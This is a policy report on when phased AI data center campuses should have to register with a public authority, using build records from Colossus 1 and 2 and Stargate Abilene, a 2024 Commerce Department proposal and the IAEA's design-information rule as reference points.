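# When an AI data center built in phases should have to register

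## What registration is for and how an AI campus is built

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of specialized chips for training and running AI systems. The largest are campuses, which a developer plans as one project but builds and switches on in phases, often one or two buildings at a time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, tracks 99 such sites through satellite images and permits. The largest of these, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1,246 megawatts (MW) of capacity for computing equipment alone.

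Various proposals would require companies to register large AI data centers with a public authority. They usually set a size threshold, in megawatts or computing capacity, but don't specify when the duty to register begins. On a campus that takes years to fill, it could begin at any point from the developer's decision to build to the day the last rack joins the network. The event that starts the duty is called the trigger event. It directly affects the lead time, which is the number of days between the registration notice and the moment the facility can run above the threshold.

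### Registration, licensing and periodic reporting

Registration is a duty to tell a public authority that a facility exists or that someone plans to build it. The company can carry on building once it has filed, whereas under licensing it must wait for permission before it builds or operates. Periodic reporting is a duty to file figures at fixed intervals, usually every year, while the facility runs. A register can include such reports, but a report on last year's electricity use doesn't give advance notice of a new site.

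Two bills pending in the U.S. Congress show the difference. The *GRID Act* (2026) falls on the licensing side. It would forbid companies to build or operate data centers of 20 MW or more unless they operate off the electric grid, and it provides for a federal certificate. S. 5061 would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their most capable models at least 21 days before release, but would not give the agency power to stop the release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, treats this requirement as a checkpoint that falls short of licensing.

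Academic proposals separate the duties similarly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sorts the requirements on AI companies into four groups: notice before a frontier training run (training a leading-edge model), information about physical and cyber security, reports on large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and safety test results. Authorization to train is a further step that would let only developers that accept oversight assemble the necessary chips. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) likewise covers both chip sellers reporting their transfers and cloud providers refusing service to unlicensed firms.

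### Four purposes and the lead time each needs

Nobody has yet run this kind of register, so lead times can only be rough estimates, but the purposes of registration differ enough for them to be useful.

The value of an inventory of computing capacity depends on how complete it is. A notice filed some weeks after a site opens would serve as well as one filed years before, provided the company keeps it up to date. The public record is far from complete. Epoch AI's database covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%, according to its *Methodology*. Epoch expects about four in five of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, and it often cannot find out who uses a site.

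One objection to a wide inventory is the number of sites it would cover. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) finds that declaring every data center above about 5 MW would take in hundreds or thousands of sites, including some that run classified government networks. According to a 2024 figure, over 80% of data center power served purposes other than AI, though the share is probably lower now. The paper favors monitoring the chips themselves. For a national register, the same objection supports a higher threshold, or a definition that counts AI chips instead of all electrical load.

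Preparing security and inspection takes months, because an authority has to agree on access, clear its staff, learn the layout and perhaps install its own equipment. Six months' notice before the threshold crossing (the date on which usable capacity first exceeds the size in the rule) seems a fair minimum. If the authority also wants to protect the site during construction, it needs notice before work starts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that building at gigawatt scale involves thousands of people from several organizations, and that vetting them all is hard. Stargate Abilene, the OpenAI campus in Texas, had around 3,000 workers on site in July 2025.

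An authority needs the longest notice if it wants to influence the design. Changing the layout becomes expensive once the developer has ordered the cooling plant and poured the foundations, so the notice has to arrive before construction and preferably before the permit applications are final. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) puts the time from construction to operation at just over a year to about 3.6 years for the sites Epoch tracks. One to three years' notice is therefore a reasonable target, although xAI reportedly built its first Colossus cluster in 122 days. Registration alone doesn't let the authority attach conditions, so it has to ask the developer for changes or use a power it holds on other grounds, such as a permit or a tax benefit.

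A notice filed a few weeks to a few months before the threshold is crossed is probably enough to warn of a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* notes that the most capable systems take months to train and occupy a large fraction of a company's computing power during that time. A notice on the day of the crossing could therefore still precede the finished model, but it would leave no time to act before the run begins. Notice three years ahead adds little, since the developer may not yet know what it will train. A site notice also cannot replace notice of the run itself, because a company can use a campus to serve customers with existing models for a year and then switch it to training without adding a building.

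### The stages of a build

A project starts with site control, when the developer buys or leases land or pays for an option on it. At about the same time, the developer requests power, because the availability of power largely determines where a big site can go. Distance to users matters much less. Epoch calculates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order of ten seconds to write a thousand-word answer.

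The Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure* (2025) describes three ways to obtain electricity: buying it from the local utility, contracting with a particular plant that delivers through the utility, or generating it on site. Developers may prefer whichever is fastest, since a data center typically takes less time to build than a power plant. The plan at Abilene was to start on its own gas turbines and add grid power later. Many projects that developers ask utilities about are never built, or are at least far from construction. PPL, a Pennsylvania utility, counted over 60 gigawatts (GW) of potential data center projects in its territory, of which just over 13 GW had reached advanced planning.

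Permitting comes next or happens in parallel. A site normally needs an air permit because its backup diesel generators pollute when they run, and it usually also needs water and building permits. State and local authorities handle most of this permitting, and the Congressional Research Service found no federal permit process that covers every project. Applications can reveal blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the facility owner, though local governments differ in what they publish.

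It is harder for outsiders to find out when a project was financed or its chips were ordered. In Epoch's cost model, one gigawatt of computing power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for buildings, land and utility works. The chips can be bought late, since Epoch assumes only three months between a chip's sale and its deployment. A developer may therefore have every permit before anyone has decided which chips to install.

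Physical work begins when the developer clears land or starts retrofitting an existing building. The developer then builds the shell (walls and roof) and the cooling plant. Cooling takes up a lot of space because a rack of 72 current Nvidia processors draws over 100 kilowatts, around ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Liquid carries the heat away from the chips, and large fan units or cooling towers outside the building release it. That equipment is usually visible in satellite images, along with the backup generators and the substation.

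Energization is the first delivery of electricity to a building or its equipment. Crews can then power up the racks and network them so that thousands of chips can work on one job, and the first workloads follow. By default, Epoch AI assumes that interior work, rack installation and network integration take 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and it uses a later date if cooling or power is still missing. Some companies call a site "operational" when it draws power, and others when its computing clusters come online.

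Most of these stages overlap. Power requests, permits and financing usually run side by side, and crews can install racks in one hall while electricians still work in the next. On a campus, construction and fit-out repeat for each phase, so the first building may be in use for training a model while bulldozers clear ground for the last. Plans also change. Crusoe, the company developing Abilene, cut its Goodnight project in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four, and Microsoft paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. A register of planned capacity therefore needs correcting when plans grow or shrink.

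### Units of capacity

IT power is the electricity available to the computing equipment. Facility power also includes the power used for cooling and lighting, plus losses, and is 20 to 50% higher than IT power across the sites Epoch covers. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Epoch assumes a PUE at peak capacity of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for other operators. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, so a regulator who relied on electricity bills would underestimate the capacity of many sites.

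Power is a stand-in for computing capacity. Engineers measure computing capacity in operations per second (OP/s) at a stated numerical precision, because a chip performs more operations per second when each number takes up fewer bits. Capacity can also be given in H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total peak performance. Epoch counts one H100 as 1.979 × 10^15 OP/s at 8 bits.

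President Biden's executive order of October 2023 offers a threshold to convert. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) recounts, its reporting requirement covered clusters above 10^20 OP/s with networking above 100 gigabits per second. In chips, at 8 bits, that is:

10^20 ÷ (1.979 × 10^15) ≈ 50,500 H100e

Epoch lists Abilene at 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW of IT power. At the same ratio, the threshold corresponds to:

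50,500 ÷ 1,019,000 × 824 MW ≈ 41 MW of IT power

With a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would need 49 to 57 MW. Power needs also depend on the hardware. With the hardware at Amazon's New Carlisle campus (818,000 H100e on 1,037 MW), the same capacity would need about 64 MW of IT power. If a rule counted 16-bit operations instead, the threshold would be roughly 101,000 chips and twice the power, because an H100 performs about half as many of them.

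The ratio of computing capacity to power also changes over time at a single site. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the campus's IT power will grow from 237 to 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, while its computing capacity rises from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. A campus can therefore cross a threshold in megawatts and a threshold in OP/s in different years.

### Chip owner, facility operator and user

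A single site can involve a chip owner, a facility operator that runs the buildings, and a user, the company whose workloads run there. Sometimes all three belong to one group, as in Omaha, where Google owns the chips and Epoch names Google DeepMind as a possible user. At Abilene, Crusoe develops the campus, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds that a system's location does not determine who uses it, since customers can use many systems remotely through cloud services.

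The facility operator, the chip owner and the user may be different companies, and each knows different things that a registration rule might ask about. The operator knows when electricity reaches a building, but in a colocation center, where customers rent space for their own equipment, it may not know how many chips they have installed. The chip owner knows the installed capacity. Only the user can be relied on to know when a training run will start, and the contracts that connect the three are often secret. A rule that puts the duty to register on "the data center" without naming a party is likely to leave gaps.

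### US law at the end of 2026

No federal law in force appears to require anyone to register an AI computing cluster as such. The 2023 executive order came closest, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finalized the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. In the mid-2026 policy paper *Information Is Power*, Maksimov found that data center operators face no standardized reporting on electricity use or load behavior, and that large loads do not have to register under the grid's reliability standards. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) was running a voluntary pilot survey of 196 operators, and its administrator has said the agency intends to conduct a mandatory national survey. An agency could not begin new data collection immediately, because the Paperwork Reduction Act first requires an approval that takes months (Congressional Research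 Service, 2026).

Several disclosure bills are pending in Congress, most of them about electricity and water. Senator Mark Warner's S. 5054 is the most relevant to timing. It would cover data centers of 25 MW or more, whether or not they run AI, and would require new ones to file estimates at least 180 days before operations and reports every year after that. A company that knowingly failed to comply could be penalized up to $100,000 a day. King & Spalding's list of the disclosures includes water, electricity, emissions, backup power and property setbacks, but nothing about chips or computing capacity. Unless the bill defines "operations" precisely, a company could choose what counts as the start of operations, and therefore when its estimates are due.

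The Data Center Oversight Act, which Representative Eugene Vindman introduced in late October, would apply earlier in a project. The EIA would collect and publish information on proposed as well as existing data centers, including their ownership, with fines of up to $1 million a day, as Edwards (2026) reported in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*. A third bill would require AI data centers above 50 MW to submit annual environmental reports to the Environmental Protection Agency, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Those reports would give no notice of a site before it opens.

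King & Spalding thought Warner's bills were unlikely to pass in their current form before the session ends. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers starting in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the party as eager for oversight of AI companies and data centers but undecided on what form it should take.

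## Colossus and Abilene: when each phase came online

This report tests every trigger event against Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, and Stargate Abilene in Texas. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built both Colossus sites, and Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of their chips. Colossus 1 occupies a former Electrolux factory, Colossus 2 combines an existing building with new power and cooling equipment, and Crusoe built Abilene on cleared land. These very different starting conditions affect how long each site took to reach a given size, and therefore how much warning a registration rule could have provided.

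### Two reference thresholds

The lower threshold, 10^20 OP/s, comes from a rule that the Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). A company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it acquired, developed or came to possess a cluster above that size, or planned to do so within six months. The rule would have covered only clusters whose machines were networked at more than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the executive order.

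The department measured a cluster's size by its theoretical maximum performance, so a half-idle cluster would have counted in full. It excluded sparsity, a technique for skipping multiplications by zero that doubles the performance figures on Nvidia's data sheets. It did not specify a numerical precision. The threshold is about 50,500 H100e at 8 bits, the precision that Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use.

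The department estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters at the time, and it expected to update the thresholds as the technology advanced. This report therefore also tests a hypothetical threshold ten times as large, 10^21 OP/s, or about 505,300 H100e.

One Nvidia Blackwell chip (a B200 or B300) equals about 2.5 H100e, according to Epoch's figures. The two thresholds are therefore roughly 20,000 and 200,000 Blackwell chips.

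### The build records

The table below draws on Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, *Colossus 2* and *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*. The "day" column counts days from the first visible construction. All capacity figures are Epoch's estimates, and the last column gives the basis for each date.

| Site | Date | Event | Day | H100e | IT power | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Apr 24, 2024 | Construction starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | Visible work |
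| | Aug 11, 2024 | First chips running | 109 | 25,000 | 35 MW | Estimate |
| | Sep 2, 2024 | More chips running | 131 | 100,000 | 139 MW | Estimate |
| | Feb 17, 2025 | 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online | 299 | 200,000 | 278 MW | Company statements |
| | Jul 22, 2025 | 30,000 B200s added | 454 | 276,000 | 340 MW | Estimate |
| Colossus 2 | Feb 28, 2025 | Land clearing starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | Visible work |
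| | Oct 19, 2025 | First cluster | 233 | 278,000 | 239 MW | Estimate from images and a company filing |
| | Apr 6, 2026 | Second cluster | 402 | 556,000 | 490 MW | Estimate from images and a company filing |
| | Jun 15, 2026 | Next expansion | 472 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | Estimate from images and a company filing |
| | Feb 25, 2027 | Building 3 | 727 | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | Projection |
| Abilene | May 31, 2024 | Land clearing starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | Visible work |
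| | Sep 26, 2025 | Building 1 | 483 | 127,000 | 103 MW | Images and company announcement |
| | Dec 24, 2025 | Building 2 | 572 | 255,000 | 206 MW | Estimate from a state filing and images |
| | May 23, 2026 | Buildings 3 and 4 | 722 | 509,000 | 412 MW | Estimate |
| | Sep 10, 2026 | Buildings 5 and 6 | 832 | 764,000 | 618 MW | Company statement |
| | Nov 1, 2026 | Buildings 7 and 8 | 884 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Estimate |

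xAI's often-repeated figure of 122 days for the first Colossus cluster falls between the two dates in August and September 2024. The table leaves out a dip in the autumn of 2025, when Epoch's estimate for Colossus 1 fell to 209,000 H100e for several weeks while xAI was changing the cooling equipment.

Epoch had an unusually good source for the size of each step at Colossus 2. SpaceX's S-1, the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public, describes a first cluster of about 110,000 processors, a second of the same size, and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. Epoch looked for satellite images in which the site had enough cooling and power to run each step. The dates in the table therefore appear to be the dates of images, and a cluster could have started some weeks earlier. In the image of January 13, 2026, the cooling for the second cluster was almost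 complete, so that cluster probably came online between then and April 6.

Colossus 2 seems to have grown again since. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed it at 946 MW on November 6, but a later Epoch overview lists 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. Epoch's site record, last updated in August, has no date for this increase. Both thresholds are far below these figures, so the increase doesn't affect the crossing dates.

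The evidence for Abilene varies by building. Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30, 2025 that the first phase was running, and a satellite image from four days earlier showed Building 1 complete and Building 2 still under construction. Epoch took Building 2's completion date from a Texas regulatory filing and found that it matched the images. Oracle wrote on April 22, 2026 that 200 MW, the capacity of two buildings, was operational. Buildings 3 and 4 already looked finished from outside in March, so Epoch assumed they needed another month.

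The evidence for Buildings 5 and 6 is firmer. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Oracle as saying in its September earnings call that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. The buildings may have been ready before the call, though Epoch could not confirm that they were operating in late July.

The date for the last two buildings is less well supported. Epoch judged that Building 8 looked about the same in March 2026 as Building 3 had in September 2025, and added the seven months it thought Building 3 had needed from that point. But Epoch now lists Building 3 as starting operation in late May, eight months after the September image. With that revised date, the same reasoning gives mid-November for Building 8.

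Epoch has revised the Abilene dates before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), published on April 17, already counted four buildings as operational, 36 days before the date Epoch now uses. According to its *AI data centers updates*, Epoch added Buildings 5 and 6 to the database only on October 28, 48 days after Oracle's call.

The table also splits Abilene into more parts than its developer, Crusoe, does. Data Center Dynamics reported that Crusoe planned two phases, with two buildings and just over 200 MW in the first and six buildings in the second, totaling 1.2 GW of facility power by mid-2026. Epoch estimates that the second phase came into use in three steps over more than five months. The table excludes the neighboring 900 MW site that Crusoe is developing with Microsoft.

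### When each site crossed the thresholds

| Site | Above 10^20 OP/s | Days from visible construction | Above 10^21 OP/s | Days from visible construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Sep 2, 2024 | 131 | Never | – |
| Colossus 2 | Oct 19, 2025 | 233 | Apr 6, 2026 (est.) | 402 |
| Abilene | Sep 26, 2025 | 483 | May 23, 2026 (est.) | 722 |

All three sites crossed the lower threshold early and by a wide margin. Colossus 2 and Abilene crossed it with their first block of capacity. Colossus 1 started with only 25,000 H100e and crossed with its second block about three weeks later. It had twice the necessary capacity on September 2, 2024, nine days before the Commerce Department published its proposal. Building 1 at Abilene has two and a half times the threshold capacity, and the first cluster at Colossus 2 has five and a half times. Even if Epoch's capacity estimates were 40% too high,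 each site would still have exceeded the threshold on its crossing date.

Colossus 2 and Abilene crossed the higher threshold only after their first phase. Colossus 2 crossed it with xAI's second cluster there, 169 days after the first. Abilene crossed it with Buildings 3 and 4, 239 days after Building 1 and partway through what Crusoe counts as the second phase. Colossus 1 peaked at 276,000 H100e, only 55% of the threshold.

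Most of the dates in the table are the latest plausible ones, because the records show capacity rising in large steps, while crews install chips rack by rack. At Abilene, Oracle began delivering racks in June 2025, and Epoch estimates that Building 1 holds about 50,000 Blackwell chips. About 20,000 of them, or 40%, would exceed 10^20 OP/s. If Oracle installed the chips at a steady pace from late June to September 26, Abilene crossed the lower threshold in early August, around day 430. Colossus 1 must have crossed it between August 11, when the site had half the necessary capacity, and September 2. A regulator using these dates would therefore overestimate its lead time by up to three weeks at Colossus 1 and perhaps by nearly two months at Abilene.

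The higher threshold is less sensitive to gradual installation because each site crossed it near the end of a step. At Colossus 2, xAI needed over 80% of the second cluster to cross it. At Abilene, the estimate for four buildings exceeds the threshold by less than 1%. Epoch's chip counts imply about 50,400 chips per building, or 201,600 in four. Crusoe's round figure of 50,000 per building would give 200,000, almost exactly at the threshold. A rule that applies above 10^21 OP/s might then not have covered Abilene until Buildings 5 and 6 were in use, up to 110 days later. The May 23, 2026 crossing date is therefore the least certain in the test set.

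The Commerce Department's proposal applied to clusters, whereas Epoch counts everything on a site, whether or not the buildings share a network. The dates above treat each site as one cluster. This is probably right for Abilene, since Crusoe says the finished campus will support hundreds of thousands of chips on a single network. It's less clear for Colossus 2. If xAI runs its first two clusters there separately, each has about 278,000 H100e and neither reaches the higher threshold. The June 2026 expansion might then be the first to reach it, provided that its 220,000 or more processors form one cluster. That would move the crossing from April 6 to June 15.

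A campus can be used for frontier training long before it is complete. Oracle said in the September call that OpenAI had trained the newly released GPT-6 Astra at Abilene. Two of the eight buildings were still unfinished at the time of the call, and much of the training probably took place when only two to four were running.

### Why the first crossing took 131, 233 and 483 days

The spread mostly reflects how much the developers had to build before anyone could install chips. Crusoe started at Abilene with bare ground. On June 28, 2025, almost 13 months after land clearing began, Building 1 was close to finished and its chillers were in place. Filling it with chips took about three more months. Constructing the building and its plant therefore took roughly four-fifths of the 483 days.

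xAI built Colossus 1 in a building that already had walls and a roof, but it still had to bring in power and cooling and install the racks. The whole job took 131 days, which is less than Epoch's default of 150 days for the fit-out alone. So xAI saved time by skipping the construction stage, but it also worked unusually fast.

Colossus 2 falls in between. It too had an existing building, but xAI added a lot of equipment next to it. By September 8, 2025, day 192, the site had a battery facility and 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW. Several gas turbines stood across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI may have put them to get faster approval, but crews had not yet fully connected them. They looked connected in the October image, and Epoch dates the first cluster to that month. Power and cooling seem to have determined how soon the cluster came online.

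Abilene's 200 MW substation, which dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024, had enough capacity for Buildings 1 and 2, so grid power did not delay them. Crusoe says it energized both within a year of starting construction. Power became a tighter constraint for the later buildings. A second, 1 GW substation was still incomplete in September 2025, and Crusoe built a 300 MW gas plant to supplement the grid while it waited for more capacity (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*).

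The size of the first block explains part of the difference between xAI's two sites. xAI switched on Colossus 1 in smaller pieces, so it crossed the lower threshold early, while Colossus 2 started with a larger cluster and crossed later. Colossus 2 added power at least as fast, reaching 239 MW in 233 days, while Colossus 1 took 299 days to reach 278 MW. Size doesn't explain why Abilene was slower, since its Building 1 needs less power than either Colossus site had when it crossed the threshold.

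The start dates are also not fully comparable. Epoch AI counts from the first visible land clearing or construction, which it checks against satellite images or local permits. Such work is easy to see on open ground, but workers in an existing building can strip out old equipment and install cables for weeks without changing anything visible from above. The first sign at Colossus 1 was a new road, so the real interval there may be longer than 131 days. None of the three figures includes the time spent finding a site, requesting power or negotiating leases.

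Both Colossus sites took much less time than GlobeSt's range of just over a year to about 3.6 years. That range may describe the time to a full gigawatt, which Epoch also tracks. Three sites, two of them from one company, are too few for an average, but they show the range of cases a rule has to handle. A converted factory can go from visible construction to the threshold in less than the six months an authority would need to prepare inspections, while a campus on open land can take 16 months to bring its first building online.

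## Registering at the decision to build

xAI would have had to file by early March 2024 to give an authority six months' notice of Colossus 1. That is more than seven weeks before the first visible work on the site, so only a trigger that precedes construction could have produced such a notice. The earliest candidate is the decision to build. Nothing has been built at that point, so the rule has to use planned capacity, which is the capacity the developer intends the site to have at a stated date or at full build-out. The rule also has to set a date for the decision, which is made inside a company and often gradually.

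### What proves a decision

A vote by the board of directors leaves a dated record and usually comes before the company spends heavily. But the company controls when the board votes and on what. The board can approve a budget for several sites at once, release money one building at a time, or leave the decision to an executive. Outsiders also rarely see the minutes.

A loan agreement is easier to check because the lenders hold copies, but it can come late. Crews started clearing land for an expansion next to Stargate Abilene in November 2025. The following March, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped their plans for the expansion after drawn-out financing negotiations (Tom's Hardware, *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports*, 2026). Under a rule tied to financing, the developer might not have had to give notice even though land clearing had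 begun. The largest cloud companies can also pay for a site with their own cash, in which case there is no loan agreement to trigger registration.

A chip order is the best measure of computing capacity, but it may be the last commitment a company makes. At Abilene, the first racks arrived more than a year after land clearing began. A company may also order chips for all its sites together and decide later where to install them.

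A power contract specifies a site and a number of megawatts, and the utility can confirm both. A request for power is much weaker evidence, because many projects in utilities' queues never get built. Contracts don't cover every case, though, because a developer that generates its own electricity may not need one before the site opens.

Public announcements are the weakest evidence of a decision to build. According to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*, the joint venture behind Stargate had reportedly signed no contracts, while Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank, the venture's Japanese partner. An authority that relied on the announcement might have expected notice from the wrong party.

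A workable rule would start the duty to register at the earliest of these commitments: approval of spending on a named site, a construction contract, a power contract, a lease with a tenant, or an order for chips assigned to the site. The start of construction would trigger the duty if none of these already had, because by then somebody must have decided to build.

### Full build-out or the next phase

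With a threshold of 10^20 OP/s, it hardly matters whether the rule counts the whole campus or only the next phase. Crusoe's first phase at Abilene, two buildings with about 255,000 H100e, is five times that threshold on its own. With a threshold of 10^21 OP/s, Crusoe or Oracle would have had to register at the outset only if the rule counted the whole campus, because the first two buildings come to half the threshold and the finished campus to twice the threshold. The first cluster at Colossus 2 would also have been below the higher threshold if xAI had counted it alone.

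Counting only the next phase would also reward companies for dividing a campus into small phases. Counting the full build-out can overstate a campus's eventual size, because developers sometimes cut their plans, as Crusoe did with its Goodnight project. For a registration duty, overcounting is the less harmful mistake, because an unnecessary notice creates some paperwork for the company and a correction for the authority, while a missing notice deprives the authority of its lead time.

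A rule can use planned capacity at full build-out to decide whether a site is large enough to register, and the first binding commitment to any phase to decide when it must do so. The notice should list the phases the company has committed to separately from those it may still drop, so that readers don't mistake the register for a forecast of what will be running.

### The Commerce Department's six-month window

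The Commerce Department's September 2024 proposal offers a way to avoid having to establish when a company made a decision. Companies would have reported every January 15, April 15, July 15 and October 15 on the covered activities they planned for the following six months. They would have had to report any such plan they had on the reporting date, regardless of when they made it.

The Federal Register text is inconsistent about when the six months begin. The rule itself counts them from the notification, but the explanatory part counts them from the end of the quarter, which would end the April window on September 30.

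The notification could have been a short email. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge, would then have sent questions, though the proposal set no deadline for sending them. The company would have had 30 calendar days to answer, 14 days to complete a filing that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to answer requests for clarification. The topics BIS had to cover all concerned AI models: their training, the ownership of their weights, the results of safety tests and other safety information. The executive order had called for the location and total computing power of each cluster. BIS could have asked about these, since its list of topics was open-ended, but the proposal did not require it to.

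After filing a notification, a company with no further covered activities would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. This would be useful in a register of plans, because a company that had dropped a project could not just stop reporting. But the rule text required these confirmations only from companies that had already filed a notification, so BIS could not have told a company with no plans from one that had failed to report them.

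### When "developing" a cluster begins

The duty would have applied to a company "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of a cluster above the threshold. This wording leaves unclear whether the six months end when the company starts work on the cluster or when the cluster is finished.

Several passages support reading the start of work as the trigger for registration. The explanatory part describes the covered activities as "developing, or having the intent to develop within the next six months", a model or cluster, and the law firm Paul, Weiss (2024) repeated that wording in its advice to clients. The executive order also referred to a "potential" large-scale cluster. If "developing" meant only completing a model or cluster, it would add little to "coming into possession".

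However, the rule text defines a cluster by the machines it has and the performance they can reach, and a cleared field has neither. A company could argue that it develops a covered cluster only once enough chips are on the network. It could have defended that reading, but "developing" more naturally describes an activity that takes time, so the reading that requires earlier registration seems better.

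The rule's wording also creates a problem for an inventory, because it covered only those coming into possession of a large cluster, while the executive order covered anyone who possessed one. Under a literal reading, a company that finished its cluster and planned nothing more could have filed seven negative reports and then stopped reporting, with the cluster still running.

AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) as proposed but not enacted. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) did collect information once, through a mandatory survey it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models.

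### Notice dates at Colossus and Abilene

The table shows when companies would have had to report the three sites if the rule, with its threshold of 10^20 OP/s, had been in force throughout. The finished-cluster columns count to the crossing dates already established. The last column assumes that developing a cluster begins with visible construction. Its lower figure applies if the company first reported on the first quarterly date after work began. Its higher figure applies if the company already had the plan on the earliest quarterly date whose window included the start of work.

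| Site | Threshold crossing | First notice, finished-cluster reading | Lead time | Lead time, start-of-development reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Sep 2, 2024 | Apr 15, 2024 if planned by then, otherwise Jul 15, 2024 | 140 or 49 days | 49 to 231 days |
| Colossus 2 | Oct 19, 2025 | Jul 15, 2025 | 96 days | 187 to 369 days |
| Abilene | Sep 26, 2025 | Apr 15, 2025 | 164 days | 438 to 620 days |

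On the finished-cluster reading, an authority would get less than the six months' notice it would need to prepare inspections at any of the sites. This is because the reporting dates are three months apart and each notice covers the next six months, so a cluster that a company plans well in advance first appears in a notice three to six months before completion. To guarantee six months' notice, each notice would have to cover the next nine months, and the company would still need to have a plan nine months ahead.

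Visible work on Colossus 1 began nine days after April 15, 2024, so xAI very likely had a project by April 15. Outsiders can't tell whether it already planned to exceed 50,500 H100e by mid-October. If it did not, its first notice would have come on July 15, 49 days before the crossing. If BIS had sent its questions that same day and xAI had taken its full 30 days to respond, the answers would have arrived 19 days before the crossing.

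Epoch AI's October 19 date for Colossus 2 is only the date of a satellite image, and it falls four days after the April 2025 window closed on October 15. If xAI had switched the cluster on a few days earlier, the April notice would have covered it, and the lead time would have been about six months instead of 96 days. In practice, xAI's own schedule would have mattered more than either date. A rule based on plans gives more warning of developers with optimistic schedules. A company that expects to finish in September has to report in April even if it slips to November, while one that expects to finish in November does not, even if it finishes early.

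At Abilene, Oracle probably had enough chips running by early August, which would cut the 164 days to about 111. If the six months start at the end of the quarter, the site falls inside the window by only four days, from September 26 to September 30.

The start-of-development reading adds the most lead time at Abilene, where construction took longest. It would not have helped with Colossus 1 unless xAI already had its plan in January or April. It also leaves unclear who develops the cluster. Crusoe cleared the land and put up the buildings, but Oracle acquired the chips, so Crusoe could have argued that it was developing a data center, not a cluster. To get the longer lead times, a rule would have to count preparing a site for a cluster as developing the cluster.

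### The nuclear precedent: Code 3.1

Nuclear inspectors once relied on a notice tied to a facility's operation, but replaced it with one tied to the decision to build. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements must give it design information about new facilities. Code 3.1 of the Subsidiary Arrangements, a more detailed document, sets the deadline.

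The 1976 version required the information "normally no later than 180 days" before a facility was first due to receive nuclear material, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) quotes it. In 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors moved the deadline. According to the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009), preliminary design information is now due when the state decides to build a facility or to authorize its construction, "whichever is earlier". The state then provides further information during design, construction and commissioning.

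One reason for the change, the Carnegie Endowment explains, was that 180 days had proved too short for the agency to plan its safeguards. The timing also reflects a wider concern with hidden facilities. IAEA (2013) lists providing design information early among the measures that the Board approved between 1991 and 1993, and a separate IAEA account traces the push for stronger safeguards to the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program. Under the 180-day rule, a state could build an enrichment plant in secret for years without missing a deadline, whereas now it is in violation if it has not declared a plant that is under construction.

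Both reasons figured in the dispute over Fordow, an enrichment plant near the Iranian city of Qom. Iran accepted the modified code in February 2003 but told the agency in March 2007 that it was returning to the 180-day version. On September 21, 2009, it told the agency it was building the plant. Inspectors visited in late October and found it at an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none yet installed, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2009).

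Iran said that its atomic energy organization had received the site in the second half of 2007, that construction started then and that the plant would operate in 2011. The agency had satellite images of construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006, and several governments alleged that design work had begun in 2006. The date of the decision to build mattered for Iran's defense because Iran still accepted the modified code in 2006 but had announced its return to the old one by late 2007. Under the old rule, Iran would not have had to give notice of a plant opening in 2011 until about mid-2010, so its September 2009 letter would have been early.

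The IAEA asked to see the project manager and the original engineering drawings to check Iran's chronology. But it could find against Iran without confirming the chronology. In its view, a state could not suspend the modified code on its own, so the notice was about two years late even by Iran's dates.

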